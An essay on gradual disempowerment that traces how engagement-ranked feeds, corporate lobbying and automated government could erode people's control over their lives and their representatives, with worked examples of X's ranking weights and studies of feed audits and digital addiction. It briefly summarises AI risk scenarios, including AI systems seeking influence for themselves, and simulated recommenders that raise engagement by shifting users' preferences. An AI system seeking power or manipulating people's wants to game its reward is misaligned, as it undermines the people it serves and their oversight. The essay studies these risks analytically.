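# Gradual disempowerment through attention-capturing technology: choice, freedom and representative government

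## What is the claim, and where does it come from?

Gradual disempowerment is a slow loss of people's influence over the economy, culture and the state, without a single event that causes it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) developed the concept as a warning about artificial intelligence (AI), and by October 2026 it had reached a general audience through CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* (2026). Critics of social media had for years made the related complaint that products built to hold attention leave people less able to run their own lives and to judge their politicians.

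The claim is that people in a wealthy democracy can lose control of their lives and their government even though they can still vote, sue, complain and cancel their subscriptions. On an ordinary day, a citizen reads morning news chosen by a feed algorithm, the software that selects and orders the posts each user sees. In the evening a video service starts the next episode unless she stops it. She asks an AI assistant to explain a ballot measure, and a government agency's software decides whether she gets a housing benefit. On this view, these systems serve goals other than hers, the companies that own them spend part of the proceeds on influencing government, and a government that runs on software needs its citizens less.

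### Agency, choice, freedom and representation

Agency is a person's ability to form their own aims and act on them. A person can fail to act on an aim, for example by scrolling until one when they meant to go to bed at eleven. They can also act on every aim they have without having formed most of those aims themselves, because the aims came from whoever designed their feed.

Choice comes in degrees. *Democracy Needs Reach* (2026) compares two ways a post can reach a user's screen. A friend she follows may reshare it, or the platform may show her a stranger's post because its software predicts engagement, meaning measurable activity such as clicks, likes, replies and time spent. She has much less choice over the recommended post, and the platform's guess about what she wants rests on the doubtful inference that she liked whatever she spent time watching. Economists would say her watching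 shows a revealed preference, meaning a want inferred from behaviour. That want may differ from her reflective preference, which is what she would say she wanted after thinking about it. Much of the dispute over social media is about which of the two a product should serve.

Freedom is harder to define. A person is free, on a narrow definition, when nobody forces or forbids her, and an absorbing app doesn't reduce anyone's freedom by that standard. Most writers in this debate use a wider definition, on which a free person also directs her own attention and habits, and can refuse or hold to account whoever shapes her options. Someone who accepts only the narrow definition can still accept the political half of the argument, but will find the half about apps much less alarming.

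Representative government is rule by elected officials whom citizens can inform, judge and remove. Powell (2004), in *The Quality of Democracy*, describes it as a chain in which citizens have preferences and turn them into votes, the votes select policymakers, and the policymakers make policy. Every link can fail, for example through control over information, unrepresentative election results, politicians who change party once in office, bait-and-switch campaigns or corruption. In a survey article of the same year, Powell (2004) explains why the links matter in themselves. A benevolent dictatorship is not a representative democracy even if its policies match what people want, because no institution makes the match reliable.

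After a policy is made, citizens judge its results and decide whether to keep their officials or remove them, so they need to know whom to blame. *On Policy Responsiveness* says that when responsibility is unclear, the connection between outcomes and citizens' judgement of officials weakens, and officials may have less incentive to do anything at all.

New technology could weaken this chain in several places. Feeds and AI assistants could distort citizens' views, company money could make officials less responsive to their voters, and software that decides individual cases could leave nobody for voters to blame. The chain was always imperfect, but political scientists find that policy in many countries tends to follow public opinion, more closely on some issues than on others. Technology could also strengthen the chain. Page (2026), in *AI and democracy*, imagines citizens using AI agents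 to check politicians' claims against the evidence and the politicians' own past statements, work that now takes time and expertise. He also describes a darker scenario that resembles Orwell's *1984*, and considers both possible.

### The attention economy

The idea that attention is scarce is older than the web. The economist Herbert Simon argued in a 1971 essay that information uses up its recipients' attention, much as a growing population of rabbits uses up lettuce, and so "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention" (reprinted in Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload*, 2015). He thought the recipient bore most of the cost of information, and suggested that friends work out what their newspaper cost them when they included the time spent reading it. The answer usually alarmed them, but not enough to make them cancel their subscriptions.

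Simon drew from this the design rule that an information system lightens the load on an organisation only if it takes in more information than it puts out. Advertising rewards systems that do the opposite. Michel and Gandon, in *Pay Attention* (2024), define the attention market as one in which businesses compete to capture and keep people's focused mental engagement. In their account, a platform offers a free service and records what people do with it. It uses the record to make them mentally available when an advertisement appears, and to pick one that fits their interests, beliefs and mood. Another minute of use is therefore worth money to the platform whether or not the user is glad of it afterwards.

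Simon was fairly relaxed about overload. He thought people had common sense and useful rules, such as his father's rule never to sign in the presence of a salesman, which gives people time to think. Michel and Gandon point to features that take that time away. Autoplay makes continuing the default, so people have to decide to stop. California law defines a dark pattern as an interface that substantially subverts or impairs "user autonomy, decision-making, or choice". The company's intent is a factor but is not decisive.

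Michel and Gandon also blame the attention market for polarisation, false information and a threat to democracy. They draw on more than 70 papers and books, and they are open about wanting to prompt action rather than add evidence. Their article is a good guide to how critics connect the parts of the case, but how well those connections hold depends on the studies they cite.

James Williams, who had worked at Google for over ten years, extended the argument from individuals to society in his 2018 book *Stand Out of Our Light*. *Nine Dots Prize winner James Williams on Stand Out of Our Light* (Deller, 2018) reports that he began by wondering why he had more technology than ever but found it harder to do the things he wanted to do. He reasoned that if most of a society uses a product, its makers are "designing society", and that a distracted public may lose track of its shared goals as well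 as its private ones. The description in Stanford's *Manuscript Workshop with James Williams* (2018) goes further, saying that digital technologies favour impulses over intentions and so make all forms of politics worth having impossible. That is a very strong claim to base on personal experience, political theory and well-chosen examples. Williams is more careful in diagnosing the problem. He avoids calling it addiction, partly because a product can frustrate people's aims without coming close to addicting them, so the word sets the bar for change too high.

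### From mild despotism to a whimper

The political half of the argument goes back much further, to Tocqueville's *Democracy in America*. In 1840 he warned that democratic nations had less to fear from tyrants than from guardians. He imagined citizens absorbed in small private pleasures and governed by an immense and kindly power that provides for their security, manages their main concerns and leaves them little to decide. Under this power, he wrote, "the will of man is not shattered, but softened, bent, and guided."

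Tocqueville thought it especially dangerous for people to lose their freedom in minor matters, because these come up every day. People who never manage their own affairs lose the habit of thinking and acting for themselves, and an occasional election does not restore it. In time they become unfit to choose their rulers, the one task they still have.

Life under Tocqueville's guardian resembles a life run by helpful software only in part. The guardian was a centralised state, and he traced its appeal to social equality. He counted commercial associations, a free press and the courts as defences against government. He also doubted that the arrangement could last, because he thought a people unfit to choose would choose badly, and the nation would then either create freer institutions or submit to a single master. Modern writers who fear a permanent loss disagree with him on this point.

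Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, gave a different mechanism for the slow scenario: some goals are easier to measure than others. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work, or build a model of Bob's behaviour and search it for whatever will get him to do it. Helping Bob figure out whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants is harder, because nobody can quickly test whether the help has worked. Christiano argues that machine learning widens this gap, since it lets people search enormous numbers of strategies for ones that achieve any goal they can measure over a short time.

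Institutions would then chase stand-ins for what people care about, and the stand-ins would come apart from the real thing. Profit stands in for value to customers until companies earn it by manipulating consumers and capturing regulators. Complaints to the police stand in for crime until the police suppress complaints. People notice and patch these failures for a while. Eventually the patching becomes too complex for human reasoning and needs trial and error of its own, again towards something easy to measure. There may be no moment at which everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. Christiano called this "going out with a whimper", and thought that over the short term it would look much like ordinary corporate lobbying. (A second part of the essay concerns AI systems that seek influence for themselves and bring about a sudden breakdown.)

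Carl Shulman, another writer on AI risk, argued in a comment on the essay that the slow scenario is unstable. He reasoned that people with reasonably trustworthy AI would use it to reverse things like Facebook's click-maximising manipulation, and that if they had lost the power to do so, they would go on to lose almost everything. Christiano's median expectation was that researchers would solve the technical problem well enough to avoid catastrophe.

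### The six claims of *Gradual Disempowerment*

Kulveit and colleagues cite Christiano as a forerunner, together with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who in 2002 had described human values slowly eroding under evolutionary pressure. Their own account puts the cause elsewhere. No AI system has to seek power or deceive anyone. People lose influence because institutions stop needing them. The argument runs through six claims:

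1. Governments, economies and other large social systems broadly give people what they want at present, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. Two things keep them that way: deliberate human acts such as voting and buying, and the systems' reliance on human labour and thought.
3. If the reliance shrinks, people lose some of both kinds of control, and outcomes may drift from what they want.
4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
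5. The systems affect one another, so trouble in one can make the others worse.
6. If they drift far enough, especially together, people end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and perhaps unable to keep themselves alive. The authors count this as an existential catastrophe.

The argument depends mostly on the distinction between explicit and implicit control. People exercise explicit control on purpose, by voting and buying. They have implicit control because economies and governments run on human work. A shopper can buy coffee mainly because somebody pays her to work. Without the wage, she loses her say over what the economy produces. Kulveit and colleagues note that in the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of gross domestic product, and labour's share has stayed around 60% for over a century. They make a similar argument about states, which need taxpayers,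 soldiers and officials.

They add that implicit control is hard to appreciate because nobody has seen a society without it. This is a fair point, but it also limits the evidence. No economy has yet run without human labour, so they have to reason from incentives and historical comparisons.

People can be disempowered without being poor. Kulveit and colleagues call disempowerment relative when people remain wealthy but their share of influence dwindles, and absolute when they struggle to meet basic needs. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines the loss as permanent only if people also have no realistic means of restoring their influence, though they might keep formal authority throughout. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) summarises 2024 work by Bales, which makes a finer division between domination, in which AI systems exercise power over people; incapacitation, in which they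 undermine people's power to get desirable things; and disenfranchisement, in which they play the key role in deciding humanity's future. Kulveit and colleagues' 2025 paper is mostly about disenfranchisement, while the complaint about feeds is closer to incapacitation.

That difference matters because the 2025 paper is mainly about AI replacing people and treats attention capture as a lesser part of the problem, discussed in a few passages on culture. Kulveit and colleagues use today's feeds as a precedent. Recommendation algorithms and A/B testing (trying rival versions on different users and keeping the winner) have already made content more addictive, and they fear that AI could find and exploit psychological weaknesses more efficiently. They also list social media addiction among the dangers that society has "slowly and painfully" learned to recognise, which is a mildly encouraging sign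 of what people can do given time.

The two complaints also differ in how much they assume about the future. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, says that the paper, like work by Kasirzadeh and by Krook, assumes uninterrupted progress in AI. The case against feeds doesn't need that assumption, because feeds already exist.

### The argument in five steps

The critique of social media and the writing on AI can be combined into a five-step argument. This is a reconstruction, and none of these writers makes the full argument.

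1. Weakened choice: products built to hold attention lead people to act against aims they would endorse on reflection. This comes from critics of social media, Williams above all.
2. Weakened political judgement: the same products, and later AI assistants, leave citizens worse at forming views and judging officials. Critics of social media supply most of this too, though Christiano's example of Bob and Alice is a version of it from the AI side.
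3. Business influence on government: companies spend their earnings on lobbying and elections until lawmakers and regulators serve them. Both groups say this. The historian Jill Lepore, whose warning about an "artificial state" Tech Times UK's *AI Could Leave Humans With Less Control* (2026) reports, accuses technology leaders of dismantling public choice for corporate profit. Kulveit and colleagues cite the tobacco industry's decades of pressure on policy and culture.
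4. Automated government: as software takes over the work of the state, officials depend less on citizens' cooperation. This comes from writers on AI.
5. Compounding losses: each loss makes the others harder to resist, until people can no longer reverse them. This too comes from writers on AI, chiefly Kulveit and colleagues.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, tries to connect the personal side of this argument to the political side. It examines situational disempowerment, in which a person's beliefs are false, her value judgements are not her own, or her actions conflict with her values in a given situation. Deferring to an assistant does not in itself count. If people in this condition, working with AI, outcompete people working alone, important economic and cultural work could drift away from human values without anyone having chosen it. The study treats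 the scenario of Kulveit and colleagues as a more permanent and structural form of disempowerment than the situational kind.

The other connections are weaker. Tobacco companies lobbied for decades without owning a social media platform, and a tax office can automate its decisions in a country where hardly anyone uses social media. Attention capture could do little harm to democracy while automation does a lot, or the reverse.

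## How does a feed built to hold attention work?

People write far more posts than anyone can read. On Twitter (now X), around 42 million daily users wrote some 400 million posts a day, and each read only a few hundred of them, according to *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* (2025). The aim of keeping people on the platform is too vague to determine which post a particular person should see next, so platforms predict actions they can count, such as likes and replies, and rank posts by those predictions.

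### From a few thousand posts to 35

X has published much of the code behind its "For You" feed, which makes it the best available example. When a user opens the app, the software first gathers a few thousand candidate posts. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an AI-assisted reading of the code as it stood in August 2026, describes two main sources. One keeps recent posts in memory and returns those from accounts the user follows. The other represents the user and each post as lists of numbers learned from past behaviour, then retrieves posts from accounts the user doesn't follow whose numbers best match the user's.

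A model then makes about sixty predictions for each candidate, including how many seconds she will spend on it and how likely she is to like it, reply, repost it, copy the link, or follow, mute or report the author. The model is based on Grok, the language model of Musk's company xAI. According to heise online's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm* (2026), it uses her history of likes, replies, time spent, profile visits, blocks and mutes.

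The software combines these predictions into one score for each post, then adjusts it. A second post by the same author keeps 62.5% of its score and a third keeps 43.75%, so that one busy account can't fill the screen. Posts from accounts the user doesn't follow keep 75% of their score. Another step spreads out posts that are too similar to each other.

The 50 best posts go through a visibility check, which can drop a post or put it behind a warning. Only 35 reach the screen, so the extra 15 can replace posts that fail. The check is stricter for posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, on the reasoning that wrongly hiding a post matters more when the user chose to follow its author. X adds advertisements last, which can change the order again because it places them only beside posts it considers safe for brands.

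The system adds what the user does next to the history it uses for its next predictions. If she replies to a post about immigration, the model will predict more replies from her to similar posts, whether she wrote in agreement or in anger.

### Scoring two posts

The main formula is short:

score = sum of (weight × predicted probability of each action)

The model supplies the probabilities. People at the company set the weights, and so decide how much a like or a reply should count.

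Twitter first published its weights in 2023. Social Media Today lists 0.5 for a like, 1 for a retweet, 13.5 for a reply and 75 for a reply that the post's author then engages with. Suppose the model predicts that 10% of viewers will like a holiday photo and 1% will reply to it, while 5% will like a provocative remark about cyclists and 5% will reply. Counting only likes and replies, the photo scores 0.10 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 13.5 = 0.185 and the remark scores 0.05 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 13.5 = 0.70. The remark scores nearly four times as high with half the predicted likes. If the model also predicted that the remark's author would respond to a fifth of the replies, the 75-point term would add another 0.75.

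By August 2026, X had cut the reply weight to 5 but added a bonus of 15 for original posts when the author and the viewer follow each other.

| Weights used | Like | Reply | Photo | Remark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.5 | 13.5 | 0.185 | 0.70 |
| August 2026, ordinary post | 0.5 | 5 | 0.10 | 0.275 |
| August 2026, mutual followers | 0.5 | 20 | 0.25 | 1.025 |

The bonus can change which post ranks higher. Suppose the photo comes from a friend and the remark from a stranger. The discount for strangers lowers the remark's score to about 0.21. The bonus raises the photo's score from 0.10 to 0.25, which moves it above the remark.

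Each weight multiplies the chance that this viewer will take a given action, such as liking or replying. The formula doesn't count what other people have already done, so although the reply weight in 2023 was 27 times the like weight, one reply was not worth 27 likes. Replies are also much rarer than likes, so they need a large weight to have much effect on the score.

### What the companies have disclosed

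The code released in 2023 was authentic but incomplete and "highly redacted", according to *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?* by CSMaP, New York University's centre for research on social media and politics. Musk promised to keep the code current, but Social Media Today reported in January 2026 that X had never updated it. That month X published a new version, and Musk promised another every four weeks, adding that "we know this algorithm is dumb". X (2026) released more code in May, and in August it released ranking code and the system that filters problematic content (Pensler, *Auf GitHub*, 2026).

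The later releases show X giving weight to more passive behaviour. In 2023 the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* said it was good that Twitter apparently did not predict whether a user would pause over a tweet, because ranking by pauses promotes trashy content that people can't help staring at. The code of August 2026 adds only 0.004 points for each predicted second of viewing, so 125 seconds add as much as a like predicted with certainty.

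Angry replies were a bigger problem. Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, said in August 2026 that the reply prediction had been the largest source of ragebait (posts meant to provoke anger) and that the company had known that people who replied angrily were shown more of it. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) quotes Bier as saying that a "15x boost" for friends' posts in July had cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. In the code, this boost is the 15-point bonus described above, which quadruples the reply weight. A reduction is plausible, as the example of the friend's photo shows, but Bier gave no data, and the company's claim is the only evidence for its size.

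Less is public about other platforms. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) cites reports from December 2021 that TikTok predicted how long users would watch a video and whether they would like it or comment. These signals are similar to X's, with more reliance on watch time.

### Why engagement and wants come apart

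A ranking system built this way treats what users do as evidence of what they want. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) examine what happens when that assumption fails. They imagine a platform that wants only to make its users happy but can observe only what they do. Borrowing terms from psychology, they give each user two sets of preferences. "System 1" is quick and impulsive and responds to whatever is on the screen, while "System 2" is slower and considers whether going on is worth the time. When System 1 is in control, the user continues even if she would rather stop.

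A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this misleads the platform. Suppose the first post is worth 5 points to her on reflection, because it is news of a friend. Each further post is worth minus 1 point, because she would rather be asleep. After each post, there is some chance that she goes on to another on impulse.

- At a 50% chance she sees two posts on average and comes out 4 points ahead.
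- At 80% she sees five and comes out 1 point ahead.
- At 90% she sees ten and ends up 4 points worse off than if she had never opened the app.

The number of posts viewed has risen fivefold, and anyone watching that number would think the product had improved. But if the user can foresee how her visits will go, it now makes sense for her to stay away altogether, and her use falls from ten posts to none. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan find the same pattern in their fuller model, where changes can raise engagement steadily until users suddenly quit "cold turkey".

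In the model, more engagement can be a good sign, because if the later posts become worth reading, she stays longer and benefits from it. But both kinds of change produce longer sessions, so a company can't distinguish them by session length alone. Greed makes the problem worse, but a well-meaning company with the same data would make the same mistake.

*Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* (2023) provides some experimental support for the distinction. It compared recommendations based on what people actually wanted with ones based on what they ideally wanted. People were more likely to pick the recommendations based on their actual wants and enjoyed them more, but they felt their time was less well spent, and were less willing to pay for the service or use it again. Their enjoyment is evidence against the view that tempting content simply makes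 people miserable. Their reluctance to return suggests that a company chasing clicks may also be harming its own business.

### The audit of Twitter's feed

Milli and colleagues tested whether a real engagement-based feed gives people what they say they want. They recruited 806 American Twitter users between 11 and 27 February 2023. A browser extension copied the first ten tweets the ranking algorithm had chosen for each person, hiding the tweets while it did so. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed, as a chronological feed would show them. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order. They reported which emotions each tweet expressed, which emotions it made them feel, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. For political tweets, they also judged the slant, any hostility to the other side, and how the tweet made them feel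 about each side.

Comparing the algorithmic feed with the chronological one separates the algorithm's effect from the user's own choice of whom to follow, since someone who follows angry people will see anger in either feed.

Milli and colleagues report the differences in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much ratings vary; by a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one. Compared with the chronological feed, the algorithm's selection was

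- angrier, by 0.47 SD overall and 0.75 SD among political tweets;
- more partisan and more hostile to the other political side, by 0.24 SD each;
- worse for readers' feelings about the other side, by 0.17 SD, and slightly better for their feelings about their own, by 0.08 SD.

Readers also felt more of every emotion the study measured, including happiness.

Participants slightly preferred the algorithm's choices overall, by 0.06 SD, but for political tweets they preferred the chronological feed, by 0.18 SD. Twitter's internal experiments had shown that the ranked feed kept people on the platform longer. The extra time was therefore a poor guide to what users valued, especially in politics, though they didn't dislike the algorithm's choices across the board.

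The researchers then built a third feed from the same tweets. They scored each tweet 1 if the participant wanted more like it, 0 if indifferent and −1 if not, and kept the top ten of about twenty. This feed was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than the engagement feed. But nearly all of the political improvement came from removing tweets by the other side and attacks on the reader's own side, which made the feed more comfortable and possibly narrower. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common as in the engagement feed. A variant that broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets greatly reduced hostility without showing people more of their own side.

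Some of that may come from the small pool of tweets. The engagement algorithm had picked half the tweets available to the third feed, so civil tweets from the other side may have been scarce. Participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users generally, and the study captured their feeds at a single point in time. Economists have long objected to relying on surveys because people may give respectable answers that don't predict what they will do. The audit can't rule that out, though people who ask to see fewer attacks on their own side don't seem to be trying to impress a researcher.

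A later study found a similar gap by asking users about their values instead of about tweets. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions in engagement*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) collected the feeds of 715 American users of X in September and October 2024. They used a language model to label the values that posts expressed, such as tradition or caring, and compared these with each user's stated values on a scale from −1 (perfect opposition) to 1 (perfect agreement). Posts from accounts that people followed scored 0.30, but the posts that the algorithm promoted from those accounts scored −0.15. The score for promoted posts was −0.23 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans, though it was slightly positive for Republicans in a repeat of the study.

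Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies are the cause. Users' likes and reposts matched their values well, but their replies did not, and Democrats' replies went slightly against their values. Replies made up only 6.8% of the actions, but X weighted them heavily. This explanation fits Bier's account of ragebait, but it remains a hypothesis because the study was observational and recorded only 961 actions from 149 people.

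Studies using other methods have found the same gap. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), participants reordered their feeds by the values they wanted to see, and the new order was uncorrelated with the engagement order. Young adults in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) readily distinguished what draws engagement from what an ideal feed would put first. They also cared about qualities that no single post has, such as a balance of perspectives across the feed, which scoring each post separately can't capture.

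### Could a feed change what people want?

In the cases so far, the user's wants stay fixed and the platform misreads them. A system rewarded over a long period could instead change those wants so that they are easier to satisfy.

Suppose a man engages with 10% of the gardening videos he sees and 5% of the crime videos. After watching twenty crime videos, he becomes anxious about crime and engages with 30% of them. A system that maximises engagement with only the next video will show him gardening, which yields 10 engagements over 100 videos. A system trained to maximise total engagement will show him crime videos from the start, because 20 at 5% and 80 at 30% yield 25 engagements. To learn this, it only needs data in which that sequence led to more engagement, and it doesn't need a concept of anxiety or persuasion.

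Carroll and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, demonstrated the effect with simulated users whose preferences responded to what they saw. A recommender trained for long-term engagement satisfied these users only by changing their preferences. Its recommendations scored 7.49 when judged by the preferences users ended up with, −0.08 by those they started with, and −1.09 by those they would have developed under random recommendations.

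The researchers then trained a recommender with a penalty for moving users away from those two reference points. Its score by final preferences fell to 5.28, and its score by starting preferences rose to 6.21. The penalty reduced engagement, but most of it remained. The researchers also had to choose which changes are acceptable, because people's tastes change anyway and a feed that introduces someone to opera shifts her preferences too.

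All of this happened in simulations, with users whose psychology the researchers wrote. The simulations show that the incentive exists and that a learning system can find it, but not how easily real people's preferences move or whether any company's feed has moved them in this way. The formula X published adds up predicted responses to the current post, so it is closer to the short-sighted system that shows gardening.

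A/B testing can still introduce long-term reward, because platforms favour the version that brings more people back. If one version keeps people partly by altering their tastes, platforms will tend to choose it, even though nobody designed it to alter them. Milli and colleagues also note that people tend to follow accounts the algorithm has shown them, so over time it shapes their chronological feed too, but they did not measure the size of this effect. Experiments on whether ranked feeds change political views, the most studied kind of preference, have had mixed results.

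### Infinite scroll, autoplay, variable rewards and notifications

Ranking settles which post comes next. Other features affect whether the user goes on to a next post at all.

Infinite scroll loads more posts before the user reaches the bottom of the screen. The last page of a newspaper and the "next" button on a page of search results give readers a moment to decide whether to continue, and infinite scroll removes that moment. Autoplay does the same for video by starting the next one by default. In the model of Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, both features make the user more likely to continue on impulse. They can also be convenient, for instance for someone playing music while cooking.

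Variable rewards are harder to trace to a single design feature. Most posts in a feed are dull, but now and then one is very funny or brings good news. Ferster and Skinner showed in the 1950s that pigeons peck fast and steadily when they are fed after an unpredictable number of pecks. Animals rewarded only some of the time also tend to persist longer once the rewards stop. Slot machines pay out in a similar way, and critics compare pulling down on a feed to refresh it with pulling the machine's lever.

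The comparison is only partly right. A casino sets its odds, while much of a feed's unpredictability comes from what other people happen to post. On X, a second refresh within three minutes can reuse the same pool of scored posts, so it may show little that is new. The comparison works better for people who post, because they can't tell whether a remark will get two likes or two thousand, and they can check as often as they want.

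Notifications can bring people back to an app when they aren't using it. A message that someone has replied gives a person a reason to open the app, and once she has read the reply, she sees the feed. After enough repetitions, a dull moment or the sight of her phone may be enough to make her open the app even without a notification, before she has thought about whether she wants to.

These mechanisms explain how the features could prolong use. Experiments that switch the features off are needed to measure how much use each one adds and how much of that use people regret. Courts and regulators have begun to ask similar questions.

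### Surveys and "not interested"

Platforms reply that they don't rank by engagement alone. They ask some users questions such as "How interested are you in this post?", train models to predict the answers and add those predictions to the ranking. They also offer "show less" or "not interested" buttons. Milli and colleagues describe a workshop where 18 experts from seven large platforms agreed that many platforms had added survey predictions to their ranking, and that doing so can improve user retention. This suggests that ranking by what people say they want needn't hurt a platform's business.

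X has been raising the penalty for unwanted posts. Mick, a user who read the public code, reports in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* (2026) that the weight on a predicted "not interested" went from −43.2 in August to −55.72 in December, while a like counted for 0.708. Even a 1% chance that a viewer will reject a post now lowers its score by 0.56 points. In the August version, the same chance would have taken 0.43 points from the remark about cyclists, more than its whole score of 0.275. X has also begun to label posts that try to attract replies, and according to its documentation, predicted replies to them don't count. Mick thinks this rule is already active, but the last switch for it isn't in the public code.

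A large weight has little effect if the predicted chance of the action is low. At a chance of one in a thousand, the December penalty is under 0.06 points. People press these buttons and answer surveys far less often than they scroll, watch and reply, so the models have less data to learn from. Milli and colleagues judge that the platforms currently make minimal use of such signals, and cite research in which users struggled to make their recommendations match their stated preferences even when they had controls.

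In Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan's model, coming back the next day is better evidence of a user's considered wishes than continuing to scroll, because she has had time to think. That evidence is weaker if a phone notification prompted her to return.

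## Do people use these products by choice?

More than five billion people use social media, for over two hours a day on average, and nobody forces them to. An account is free to open and easy to delete, and most people who close the app at night open it again the next day. Economists usually infer that people who keep choosing something get some benefit from it. In *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) cite estimates that a single platform gives Americans between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year in consumer surplus, which is the value users get from a service beyond what they pay for it.

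Many users seem content. In a 2020 survey of 1,933 American adults, 42% said they used their smartphones the right amount, and most said the phone made their lives better. But about 40% wanted to cut their use by more than a fifth, and 19% said the phone made their lives worse. People can complain about their phones without giving anything up, so these answers can't show how much of their use is unwanted. The survey was the first stage of an experiment that could measure this.

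### Paying people to stop, and letting them stop themselves

*Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) recruited participants through Facebook and Instagram advertisements that didn't mention phones or social media. Participants installed an Android app that recorded every five seconds which app was open, but not what they were viewing in it. The study covered Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which together took up 153 minutes of the average participant's day. Its results for "social media" therefore include some ordinary web browsing.

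The three economists define addiction as a combination of habit formation and self-control problems. A habit forms when using something today makes a person want more of it tomorrow. She has a self-control problem when she uses more of it than she would have chosen in advance. Habit alone is not a concern, since someone learning the guitar also forms a habit and may be glad of it.

To measure habit, the researchers offered a randomly chosen quarter of participants a bonus of $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Their use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. After the payments stopped, they had the same incentives as the other participants, so any remaining difference had to come from the weeks of lighter use. The bonus group still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the others over the next three weeks, and 12 minutes a day less over the three after that.

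To test self-control, the researchers gave 60% of participants, chosen in a separate random draw, a tool for setting daily time limits on each app. Changes took effect the next day, so people had to decide in advance. When time ran out, the app closed. Depending on the version, the user could reopen it at once, after a delay of two, five or 20 minutes, or not at all that day. Nobody was paid to use the tool, and someone who always sticks to their plans would have no reason to lock themselves out. Yet 89% set limits tight enough to restrict their use, and use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over twelve weeks. On average, participants were willing to give up $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks. About half the time saved went to other apps on the phone.

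### How 22 minutes becomes 31%

The study's best-known result is that self-control problems account for 31% of use. That figure is an estimate from a model, not a direct observation. In the model, a person at the moment of use acts as if each hour were worth γ more than she thought beforehand.

Comparing the two treatments gives the size of γ, or temptation. The bonus of $2.50 an hour cut use by 56 minutes a day, or about 22 minutes for each dollar. The limits cut use by 24.3 minutes a day in their first three weeks, as much as a charge of $1.09 an hour would have. If the limits removed all temptation, γ is therefore about $1.09 an hour.

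Habit then enlarges the effect. From the way the bonus group's use crept back up, the model implies that each minute of regular daily use adds about 0.49 minutes through habit. The extra use adds to the habit in turn, which gives

long-run effect = 24.3 ÷ (1 − 0.49) ≈ 48 minutes a day,

or 31% of 153.

This last step has a problem. If the model were right, the effect of the limits should have grown as old habits faded, but it shrank slightly, to 19 minutes a day in the final week. Allcott and colleagues suggest that people's motivation waned, or that habits respond differently to limits than to payments. They observed the 16% reduction but projected the 31% one. That projection may still be too low, because the limits probably left some temptation in place, and most of the researchers' alternative calculations gave larger numbers.

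Individual participants also differ widely from the average. According to the 2026 paper, self-control problems add less than ten minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%.

Participants predicted their own use fairly well. Those who received neither treatment underestimated their future use by only about six minutes a day, and those offered the bonus correctly expected its effect to last. The loss from overuse was modest, at about $4.62 per person over three weeks. Across all American users, that is some $20 billion a year, which is large but well below estimates of what the platforms are worth to them. On these figures, people use the services too much but still benefit from them overall.

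The sample was not typical of Americans, the study took place early in the pandemic, and short videos have since become far more popular. The surveys also helped people set limits to match their own ideal use, which probably made the tool more effective than it would be as an option in a settings menu. Only 5% of participants had already been using an app of this kind.

The experiment also didn't switch off infinite scroll or autoplay, so it can't show how much of the problem comes from design. Allcott and colleagues propose a useful test for such features. A feature is merely engaging if it makes people want to allow themselves more time in future, and addictive if people choosing in advance would rather not have it.

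### Is it an addiction?

Social media addiction is not a diagnosis in either of psychiatry's main manuals, the American DSM-5-TR and the World Health Organization's ICD-11, according to *Relationships between Depression, Fear of Missing Out and Social Media Addiction*. Researchers variously call it "excessive", "pathological" or "problematic" use. The manuals do recognise some addictions that involve no drug, such as gambling disorder in the DSM and gaming disorder in the ICD.

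How many people count as addicted depends on the definition. In the 2020 survey, 84% of participants often or always had at least one experience that the researchers classed as a sign of moderate addiction, such as checking the phone on waking or using it for longer than intended, and 41% had at least one sign of a more severe kind. A definition that covers 84% of people is too broad to identify a disorder, though it may describe a common nuisance well. The experiment on limits measured use beyond what people had planned, which is milder than a disorder, so its results don't depend on whether such use counts as addiction.

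The effects on wellbeing were small. The bonus raised an index of wellbeing by 0.09 standard deviations, and the limits raised it by 0.04, which could be due to chance. The gains came mainly from better concentration. Neither treatment had a significant effect on happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety or depression. Allcott and colleagues point out that 0.09 is still 25 to 40% of the effect of psychological interventions such as self-help or individual therapy, and that participants cut back for only a few weeks.

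Surveys often find more depression and loneliness among heavy users than light ones, but they can't show whether heavy use causes these problems or results from them. *Instagram Addiction in Italian Young Adults* reports that about a third of the studies in one review also found benefits, especially from purposeful use. These results are evidence against the claim that social media makes most adults miserable. They are weaker evidence about whether people use it by choice, because a person can lose an hour a day that she meant to spend otherwise without becoming unhappy.

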